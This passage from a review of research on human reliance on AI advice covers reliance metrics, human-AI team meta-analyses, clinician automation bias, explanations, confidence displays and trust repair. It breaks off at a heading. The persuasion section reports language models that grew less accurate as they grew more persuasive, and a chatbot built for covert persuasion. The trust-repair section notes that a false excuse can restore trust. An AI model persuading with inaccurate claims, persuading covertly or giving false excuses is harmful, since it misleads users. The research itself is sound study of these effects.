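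They leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, because nobody can tell from those whom she relied on.

Suppose a person makes 200 yes-or-no decisions, and keeps her first answer whenever the AI agrees with it.

| Her first answer | AI's advice | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 120 | 120 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 28 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 9 |
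| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 |

Her relative AI reliance is 28 ÷ 40 = 0.70, and her relative self-reliance is 9 ÷ 20 = 0.45. Alone, she would be right in 140 decisions (70 per cent), and the AI in 160 (80 per cent). Together they are right in 120 + 28 + 9 = 157, or 78.5 per cent. The advice helps her, but she would do better by always following it. If she always knew when to switch, the pair would be right in 180, or 90 per cent.

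She has some ability to tell good advice from bad, because she switches in 70 per cent of the cases where the AI is right and 55 per cent of those where it is wrong. Overall, she switches in 39 of the 60 disagreements and gets 37 of the 60 right. Someone who switched equally often but at random would expect to get 33 right, so her judgement about when to switch adds four correct decisions in 200.

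The two scores alone are not enough to tell whether the advice helps. If the 40 and the 20 were swapped, making her the stronger party, and both scores stayed the same, she would be right 80 per cent of the time alone but only 76 per cent with the AI. The same reliance behaviour would now be harmful instead of helpful because the mix of cases had changed.

The scores can also be unreliable for individuals. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to each judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half. People were right about 55 per cent of the time on their own, so each of a person's two scores is based on roughly four reviews. Group averages are more informative. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6 per cent and relative self-reliance was 71.9 per cent, so people kept their own answers too often.

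A perfect score on both measures is usually out of reach. Schemmer and colleagues note that if a person can't detect any pattern in the AI's errors, her best strategy is to always follow either the AI or her own judgment, whichever is more accurate overall. Accuracy on one task may also be the wrong standard. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites an argument that people can sensibly rely on an AI that is worse than they are at a task if this frees their attention for something more important.

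### Competing definitions of appropriate reliance

In April 2026, Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed how researchers measure appropriate reliance. They started with 729 search results and kept 22 peer-reviewed studies that measured it through behaviour. They found three competing views:

- The traditional view, in ten studies, compares the AI's advice with the final decision and ignores the person's first answer.
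- The appropriateness view, in another ten, uses Schemmer and colleagues' two measures.
- The dominance view, in two, covers every combination of first answer, advice and final answer, and classifies the technology's influence as beneficial or detrimental.

The measured rate of over-reliance depends heavily on the definition used. In the worked example, the AI gives wrong advice 40 times and the person ends up wrong in 31 of those cases, so over-reliance is 78 per cent on the traditional view. The appropriateness view excludes the 20 cases where both were wrong from the start, which leaves 11 out of 20, or 55 per cent. A formula in the review's appendix divides those 11 cases by all 60 disagreements, which gives 18 per cent. A reader who compares over-reliance rates from different papers needs to check the denominator first.

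It is also more informative to report results separately for correct and incorrect AI advice than to give a single total. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 per cent) as without them (40.0 per cent), so there was no sign that explanations helped them spot errors.

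Raees and Papangelis also list what the studies found about improving appropriate reliance:

| Reported influence | Intervention or condition |
|---|---|
| Positive | Cognitive forcing (making people think before they accept advice), deductive explanations, second opinions, cognitive effort |
| Negative | Difficult tasks, a poor impression of the AI, self-assessment, domain knowledge |
| No effect | Explanations by example, explanations by feature, showing the AI's uncertainty |

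This list gives the direction of the reported effects, not their size, and several entries rest on a single study. A designer may be unable to change some of the factors, such as task difficulty. The "no effect" entry for explanations by feature omits a result from one of the 22 studies. When Schemmer and colleagues highlighted the words that had influenced the AI, relative AI reliance rose from 29.6 to 38.9 per cent, although the increase was only just statistically significant.

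The review's main conclusion is that reported trust is a poor indicator of whether people rely on AI appropriately. Raees and Papangelis argue that people can express high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them. They did not pool the correlations between trust and behaviour, so this conclusion is a judgement about the literature rather than a statistical result. The hotel experiment is consistent with it, since average trust was almost identical with and without explanations (4.40 and 4.45 out of 7), even though behaviour differed.

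It is unclear how far any of this applies to professionals. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, mostly crowd workers, and about a third simulated the AI instead of building one. Most tasks also had a single right answer. The relative reliance measures require one, so they don't work for much of what people now ask language models to do, such as drafting a plan.

### Signals from the body and brain

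Researchers also record heart rate, sweating, eye movements and brain activity, because they can do so without interrupting the person's work and these signals are harder to fake. But the signals are hard to interpret. For example, *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) describes a brain rhythm at the back of the head that strengthens when people pay less attention to what they see. This might happen because an operator trusts her system, or because she is tired or bored.

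One experiment used a brain-computer interface, which reads electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. Seventeen people watched a simulated drone flight in virtual reality and had about two seconds to decide whether each object was a target. A coloured marker showed the AI's classification, which was sometimes wrong. The AI was fast but less accurate in one condition, and slow but more accurate in the other. Participants were right 50.2 per cent of the time when the fast AI misled them, and 61.1 per cent when the slow one did. A program that classified their brain signals was right 70.1 and 75.8 per cent of the time, respectively.

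Baker and colleagues then simulated teams by combining the recordings. When the fast AI gave wrong advice, adding brain signals raised the accuracy of eight-person teams from 74.2 to 81.8 per cent. This suggests that people's brains can register the right answer even when they press the wrong button.

The experiment by Baker and colleagues is weaker evidence about trust. They inferred "blind compliance" from accuracy and response patterns, and the classifier's task was to identify targets, not to estimate trust. Speed and accuracy also changed together, so the experiment cannot show which made the difference. The team results come from more than 11 million simulated decisions, but all reuse recordings from the same 17 people, who never worked together.

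### Tracking trust in real time

A questionnaire at the end of a session doesn't measure how trust changed during it. According to the National Academies, failures affect trust more than successes do, and trust can take time to recover. They call for models of how trust evolves. The simplest way to track these changes is to ask more often, and McGrath and colleagues cut the 12-item scale to three items for this purpose. The short form also predicted people's intentions, but even three questions are too many for a pilot in the middle of a manoeuvre.

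Another approach is to infer trust from a run of decisions. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, describe earlier work that treats trust as a hidden state. Suppose a person in a high-trust state follows advice 90 per cent of the time, and one in a low-trust state 40 per cent. If the two states are equally likely at first and she rejects one piece of advice, the probability that she is in the high-trust state falls to

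(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14.

The model can update its estimate of a user's trust after every decision without interrupting her. But she may reject advice because it is obviously wrong and still trust the system as much as before.

Henrique and Santos explicitly use reliance as a stand-in for trust, rather than guessing at a person's state of mind. They define miscalibration as the reward a team could have earned with the best possible decisions, minus the reward it did earn. Their program learns from past cases whether the person's or the AI's opinion is likely to be better in the current circumstances, and indicates which to trust. On three existing datasets, following its advice would have increased rewards by 10 to 38 per cent. They have not yet tested how people respond to it in live use.

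Their measure also mixes trust with competence. With one point for each right answer, the pair in the worked example scores 157 out of a possible 200, so its miscalibration is 43. Twenty of those 43 points come from cases where both the person and the AI were wrong, so the person would lose them even if she knew exactly when to trust the AI over herself.

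## Controlled experiments on when people follow AI advice

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that had measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the pairs did worse than the better of the two alone, although one might expect a person to at least match that by taking the AI's good advice and ignoring the bad. The gap was small by the usual conventions, with a Hedges' g (the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores) of −0.23 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. The advice did help, as the pairs beat people working alone by 0.64 on the same measure.

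The loss came from tasks where people chose among fixed options (−0.27). Where people created something, such as a text or an image, the pairs did better by 0.19. That gain is based on 34 of the 370 comparisons and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't.

These experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and most used older systems that classify or predict rather than generate text. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). They had AI agents find the papers, read them and extract the numbers, and checked 30 papers at each stage. Across 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review, human-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Only 54 experiments had tested the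 AI alone, and the shortfall shrinks to 0.20 without eight outliers. The pattern therefore also appears with generative AI, but its size is uncertain.

The two comparisons answer different practical questions. A hospital deciding whether to give its doctors an AI system needs to know whether they do better with it than without it, and they usually do. A hospital deciding whether a doctor should review every AI diagnosis needs to know how the doctor and the AI together compare with the AI alone, and those results are less favorable to the doctor. Accuracy isn't the only reason to keep the doctor, since the law may require a human decision.

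### Why pairs do worse than their better member

In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision, so the result depended on whether that person knew when to overrule the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better by always following it. People classifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI, so the combination was more accurate than either one.

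Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. That is plausible, but arithmetic also explains part of the result. If the errors in the hotel task were unrelated, the AI would be right and the person wrong on about 33 of every 100 reviews, and the reverse would be true on about 15. Someone who overrules the AI without being able to tell these cases apart loses about two correct answers for each one she gains. Across all the studies they reviewed, pairs gained 0.46 over the better party when that party was the person, and lost 0.54 when it was the AI. As AI systems improve, pairs will do worse than the AI alone on more tasks unless people overrule it less often or more skilfully.

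Experts have the same difficulty. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors OpenAI's GPT-4 language model along with their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 doctors in the trial had median scores of 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it. The model alone scored 16 points more than the doctors who didn't have it. We can't tell from these scores whether the doctors rejected the model's diagnoses or never asked for them in a useful way. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial in which doctors did improve with AI help, but again were not clearly better than the AI alone.

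Splitting the work between the person and the AI may be better than having both make the whole decision. In the 2026 update, pairs came closer to outperforming both the person alone and the AI alone when each handled different parts of the task. The experiments compared differ in many other ways, so future trials would need to test whether splitting the work caused the improvement.

### Counting the same evidence twice

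Suppose a doctor starts with even odds that a patient has a disease. A shadow on a scan favours the disease by four to one, and a blood test counts against it by six to one. The combined odds are four to six, a probability of 40 per cent. An AI that has seen only the scan then reports odds of four to one. The doctor has already counted the scan, but if she treats the AI's report as independent evidence, her odds become sixteen to six, or 73 per cent, and she makes the wrong diagnosis. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

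Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, built a mathematical model of it. They express evidence as the logarithm of such odds, so that independent pieces add up. A person who neglects the overlap entirely chooses her answer by the sign of

ℓ_H + β × ℓ_A

where ℓ_H is her own evidence, ℓ_A is the AI's, and β is the weight she gives the AI. Kong and colleagues call β trust, although in the terms used so far it is closer to reliance. At β = 1 she takes the AI's evidence at face value. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that she already has. Advice can make her less accurate than she would be alone only if

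λ > 1 − β/2

and the AI is also weak enough. At full weight, this means that she must already have more than half of the AI's evidence. At half weight, she must have more than three quarters.

Lower trust protects a person from a weak, redundant AI, but it wastes the advice of a strong one. Suppose a person is right 76 per cent of the time, the AI is right 67 per cent of the time and the overlap is 0.9. Under the model's formulas, giving the AI full weight lowers the person's accuracy slightly, to about 75 per cent, and giving it a weight of 0.3 brings accuracy back to 76 per cent.

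Kong and colleagues estimated β from ChatBench, an existing experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker answered alone, then saw an answer from one of two models and could revise. In the 2,199 cases analysed, accuracy rose from 61 to 82 per cent, but the workers gave the AI only 0.285 of the ideal weight. Workers with the stronger model, GPT-4o, were right 85.1 per cent of the time, while the model alone was right 88.4 per cent of the time. Workers with the weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, were about as accurate as that model alone.

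The workers lost more accuracy by trusting the AI too little than by double counting, at least with GPT-4o, the stronger model. The estimated overlap was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, far below the level at which advice can do harm, and the data showed that the workers did not ignore it completely. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. It chose GPT-4o's answer in 92 per cent of disagreements, compared with 70 per cent for the real workers, and was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than they were. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers, who could read the model's reasoning and see when it went wrong.

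A designer should therefore try to raise trust in a strong AI whose evidence is new to the user, but not in a weak one. However, people are probably less distrustful than the figure of 0.285 suggests. Kong and colleagues worked out the AI's evidence on each question by running the model up to 50 times, but a worker saw one response and couldn't know how often the model got that question right.

### Explanations and citations

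Experiments have produced mixed results on whether explanations help people judge when to follow an AI. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites work in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and relied more on wrong advice. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. The 2024 pooled review found no significant effect of explanations on the performance of human-AI pairs, but the 2026 update found that people gained more from AI that provided explanations.

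The format of AI advice seems to matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz.

| Advice | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no advice | How often they gave the AI's wrong diagnosis |
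|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25.0 to 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63.3 to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

The ranges in the last column cover wrong diagnoses with both correct and incorrect explanations. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists find and correct the AI's errors. Their numbers give this little support, because radiologists who saw the reasoning repeated wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw no explanation. Some of the gain must come from the AI being right more often when it reasoned step by step. In cases where the advice was equally good in every format, the reasoning had no significant advantage. The evidence of danger from the ranked list is clearer, although it comes from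 only seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong.

Citations are another kind of explanation. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a system that looks up guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. Forty-six doctors, nearly all experienced in dermatology, each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw the system's answer, judged whether its sources supported it, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

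Doctors were much more likely to follow the AI when they thought its citations supported its answer. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they adopted its answer 76.9 per cent of the time if they thought a source supported it, and 34.0 per cent if they didn't. When the AI was wrong and they were right, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases without apparent support, but in only 8 of 23 with it. Citations that appeared to support a wrong answer thus seem to have misled doctors, while those that plainly didn't seem to have helped them reject it. However, Chanda and colleagues did not assign the support at random, so doctors already inclined to accept the AI's answer may have been more willing to see support in its sources.

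One possible way to reconcile these findings is that people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they expect to gain from it. An explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes a mistake easy to spot, as when a cited guideline is plainly about another disease. If checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, people don't check it, and a fluent paragraph only makes the system look competent. This fits earlier research, reported in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, which found that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify. Effort doesn't explain everything, though, because the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study did look at the citations, and a source that seemed to support a wrong answer made matters worse.

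### Displayed confidence

An AI system can also display how sure it is. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three ways of doing this on 192 people without medical jobs. Each person saw a language model's answers to eight hard medical questions, half of them wrong, and could search the web before deciding. One group was not shown the model's uncertainty. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step in the argument, or shading on the words the model was least likely to choose.

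None of the displays made people more accurate. Accuracy was 65.7 per cent without a display and between 61.7 and 64.8 per cent with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They did change behaviour. Shading the words raised agreement with the AI from 67.4 to 73.0 per cent. Scoring the steps cut the share of questions on which people searched the web from 34 to 25 per cent, apparently because some relied on the scores instead of checking. One participant in that group said the tool had already summarised all the key information.

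The scores may have been the problem, since language models are often overconfident. But *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier user studies in which calibrated confidence scores didn't lead to better decisions. Scores are calibrated when answers marked 70 per cent are right 70 per cent of the time. In one of the studies, people did better with deliberately skewed scores.

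A theoretical explanation is that the user has information the system lacks. Suppose an AI gives 100 diagnoses a confidence score of 70 per cent and gets 70 right. If it is right on 45 of the 50 where the doctor already agreed and on only 25 of the 50 where she had doubts, the score is correct on average but too high in the cases where she needs it. A useful score would have to be accurate at each level of the doctor's own confidence, so the developer would need data on her as well as on the model.

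### Answering before seeing the advice

Making people commit to an answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, because they have to think before they see the advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance. It isn't clear that the order alone makes a large difference to experts. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial of doctors in which performance improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

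*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a trivia tournament in which 23 experienced quiz players competed in teams over 24 matches, with 16 AI agents available as teammates. On some questions, the players agreed on an answer, then saw answers from two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' initial answers were right 42.8 per cent of the time, and their final answers 81.7 per cent. Always choosing the better of the two AI teammates' answers would have scored 77.6 per cent.

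The teams beat both the people alone and the AI alone, which is rare in the pooled results. One reason is that the writers designed the questions so that people and AI would fail on different ones. The players could also talk to one another, and they sometimes reached a right answer that nobody had started with.

Gor and colleagues found that teams still made both kinds of mistake. Teams failed to use the AI's help 3.9 per cent of the time, keeping a wrong answer when a correct one was on the screen. They were misled 1.7 per cent of the time, giving up a correct answer for a wrong one. Both rates were far lower than in the experiments with doctors, but they rose sharply when an AI teammate gave the same wrong answer as the team or as the other AI. If one AI gave the team's wrong answer and the other was right, the team failed to switch 64.5 per cent of the time. When both AI teammates gave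 the same wrong answer, teams with a correct one abandoned it more than 10 per cent of the time.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice may make people more likely to miss helpful advice, because people look for confirmation of what they have already said. The tournament cannot test this, since every team answered first. Gor and colleagues also report that players abandoned wrong answers more readily when an explanation cited specific clues from the question, but this finding is observational, and AI agents that cite clues may differ from the rest in other ways.

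### Difficult tasks and early mistakes

People most need help on difficult questions, where they are least able to judge it. When the quiz teams had no answer or were unsure of theirs, they adopted an AI answer 96.3 per cent of the time, and it was right in 73.4 per cent of those cases. Adopting the AI's answer is sensible for a team with nothing better to go on, but it involves hardly any checking. Practice seemed to help teams choose between AI teammates that disagreed. On the hardest questions, they picked the right one 27 per cent of the time at the start and 75 per cent by the end.

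An early mistake can also make people avoid a system for longer than is warranted. The tournament had separate questions that an AI teammate could answer without asking first, and a wrong answer lost the team points. In one match, a clue began by describing a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, and an AI teammate buzzed in with Willy Wonka at 90 per cent confidence. The answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI for the rest of the game.

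Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AI teammates than they would have by leaving them on, and captured 79 per cent of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But teams timed the muting poorly. They muted too late in 73 per cent of cases, usually by a little, and too early in 18 per cent, by almost ten questions on average. Gor and colleagues link the premature muting to early drops in accuracy, but they didn't control when the errors occurred and had to estimate what the muted agents would have done. Randomly placing the same errors early or late would give stronger evidence.

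### Doctors who received wrong advice

In a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. To measure the harm done by wrong advice, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations available to half the doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 73.3 per cent with the flawed advice and 84.9 per cent with the error-free advice, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment. If the whole effect came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.

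The course didn't make the doctors immune to flawed AI advice. But the trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may come from the lack of good advice rather than from harm done by flawed advice. Other evidence suggests that flawed advice does cause harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below the baseline.

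Experience offers some protection against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The early correct suggestions may have made the radiologists less watchful, but they all saw them, so the experiment can't show how much this mattered.

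People who agree with a wrong AI suggestion might have been wrong without it. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed cases with and without an AI system whose errors were its own rather than planted. The system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and in 93 of those the pathologist's diagnosis matched the wrong prediction. Counting all 93 as automation bias would overstate the problem, because in 81 of them the unassisted diagnosis had also been wrong. The other 12 changed from right to wrong, while 477 diagnoses in the whole trial changed from wrong to right.

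A warning can reduce the harm from faulty AI advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases and optional advice from ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three different language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

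Qazi and colleagues call this a nudge, but the traffic light also gives doctors new information, a second opinion from three more models. The doctors received both parts together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. It does suggest why this display worked when Villavicencio and colleagues' displays didn't. The scores in those displays came from the same model that had made the mistake, whereas models from other developers are more likely to catch it. The warning would presumably be weaker if all the models made the same error.

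### Repairing trust after an error

A system that has made a mistake can apologise, explain, deny responsibility or promise to do better. Most experiments on these responses use robots. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) gives typical wording for a robot that has delivered to the wrong room. Its short explanation is "I mixed up the room numbers, causing the wrong delivery". In a longer one, the robot says that its camera was smudged and that someone has cleaned it. In the denial, the robot begins with "I didn't make a mistake" and blames the room information.

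The results are mixed, but some patterns recur:

- Apologies can help when people put the error down to incompetence, according to earlier work that *When Robots Say No* (2025) reviews.
- Explanations work better when they are detailed and specific, and better still with an apology, according to the studies in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026).
- Denials do worse than apologies that accept blame, and *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that in some conditions they do worse than no repair at all.
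- Promises are a gamble. In one experiment that *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* describes, trust fell further when a robot broke its promise than when it had said nothing after the first failure.

*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) similarly found that users broadly prefer chatbot apologies that explain the error. However, they judged a single scripted apology, and the study didn't include a chatbot that didn't apologise for comparison, so it shows what people like rather than what restores their trust.

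Attempts to repair trust seem to become less effective quickly if the errors continue. *WSM-Aware HRI* reports that apologies, explanations and promises all become less effective at restoring a robot's perceived ability and integrity as failures accumulate. *When Robots Say No* describes an experiment with repeated failures in which no strategy brought trust back to its starting level, although the robot failed so often that trust may not have had time to recover. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) suggests that timing and the type and severity of the error may explain why results differ. It is less clear how long a repair lasts when the robot then works well.

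These experiments usually count a repair as a success if trust goes up, even if it doesn't become better calibrated. The longer explanation gives the user a good reason to trust the robot as before if the camera is clean again, but an apology with no change to the robot doesn't. *When Robots Say No* cites a navigation study in which the most effective explanation blamed outside circumstances. A designer who only wanted to restore trust would choose that explanation even if it were false.

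### Differences between experiments and working life

Many of these experiments pay people small sums to do unfamiliar tasks. Participants in the study by Villavicencio and colleagues earned $12 an hour, took about 24 minutes on average, and could make mistakes without harming anyone. The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, so studies of crowdworkers may understate how much professionals gain.

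Experiments on professionals simplify their work. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on doctors and language models uses fixed written cases or structured tasks. Doctors in a clinic are still gathering information when the advice arrives, and can examine the patient again if the advice surprises them.

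It is also unclear how results from a few hours of use carry over to months. The quiz teams' share of wrong final answers fell from 28 to 18 per cent over sessions of about two hours, so short experiments may end before people have learned a system's weaknesses. But long use could also make people complacent, as it has with older automation.

The most awkward difference is how often the AI is wrong. Planted errors made up half the advice in the trials of doctors in Pakistan and in Qazi and colleagues' later trial, and 30 per cent in the main part of the mammography experiment. The lung pathology system was wrong 2.3 per cent of the time. At that rate, a radiologist reading those 40 mammograms would have met about one error instead of 12. Frequent errors may put participants on their guard, in which case people would resist a rare error less often than the experiments suggest. Researchers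 plant many errors to get enough wrong advice to analyse, but this means the experiments don't test how people respond to a system that is almost always right.

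## Experiments on how AI changes what people believe

If a doctor follows a wrong AI recommendation and it changes what she believes about the disease, she may repeat the mistake with later patients, including those she sees without the AI. This is a reason to study influence as well as trust, as the Air Force programme does. A system that people trust can change their beliefs whether or not it is right, and an experiment that scores each decision separately will not detect the change.

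### Persuasion by conversation

The largest experiments concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults and tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated it again. The persuasive effect is the difference in final ratings between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive chat. Talking with GPT-4o moved people 41 per cent more than reading a 200-word message written by the same model.

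A model's persuasiveness depended more on how developers trained and instructed it than on its size. The versions of GPT-4o from August 2024 and March 2025 are probably equally large, but the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive. The researchers estimated that using ten times as much computing power in the initial training would add only 1.6 points. They also trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, and had it choose from at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point.

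Of the eight persuasion strategies tested, supplying facts and evidence worked best. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply instructing the model to be persuasive. It also made the most persuasive models less accurate. Claims by the later version of GPT-4o were accurate 62 per cent of the time when it was told to use facts and evidence, and 78 per cent under the other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, with almost 30 per cent of its claims inaccurate.

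The falsehoods themselves don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making so many claims.

In a follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare. The debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. Eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap. The gap closed when the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as a debater, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

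Participants were poor at judging whether a persuader was telling the truth. Their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

### How much of the effect lasts

In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When the 2026 team asked again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

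How much an AI conversation changes people's attitudes may also be a poor guide to how much it changes their actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI conversations raised the rate at which people signed real petitions by more than 10 percentage points, but that effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated.

All these people had agreed to discuss the issue. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion on people who had not. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used an unmodified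 chatbot, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores are spread), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw it mentioned, although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. When it did come up, the chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even after adjusting for people who never received an argument, Velez and colleagues estimated the effect at only 0.068.

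The comparison is a little unfair to covert persuasion because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect straight afterwards, when such effects are largest, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of that survey, the covert effect was 0.099. Those people were not a random group, but the figure suggests that timing explains part of the gap, though far from all of it.

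Persuasion can also make beliefs more accurate. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which talking with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. Much the same ability can make beliefs less accurate, and the outcome depends on what the developer or user tells the model to argue.

### Bias that remains after the AI has gone

An AI system can change people's judgement without arguing. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked volunteers to diagnose an invented disease from images of tissue. Each image contained dark and light cells, and the more common colour determined the diagnosis. Some volunteers saw labels from a supposed AI system, which were correct except on images with 40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light cells, where they were always wrong. People who worked without the labels rarely made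 mistakes.

In the second experiment, volunteers with the AI misjudged 35 per cent of the 40/60 images, against 6 per cent for those without it. After the researchers removed the AI, the volunteers who had used it still got 18 per cent wrong, against 5 per cent for the others. They also tended to extend the AI's error to new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which there was no right answer.

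People may need time to start looking carefully again, or they may have learned a wrong rule. The third experiment favours the second explanation, because errors hardly fell when the AI disappeared (from 37 to 33 per cent). Participants in that experiment first practised alone, to test whether this would protect them, but their error rate still rose from 7 to 37 per cent once the AI began labelling the images. About four in five said they had noticed the AI making mistakes.

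The volunteers were students and online workers doing an unfamiliar task, and the researchers tested them immediately after removing the AI. Professionals with years of training might better resist the AI's influence. However, *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) describes a case study from practice in which clinicians' decision-making changed unintentionally after repeated exposure to a model's predictions.

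### How a small bias grows

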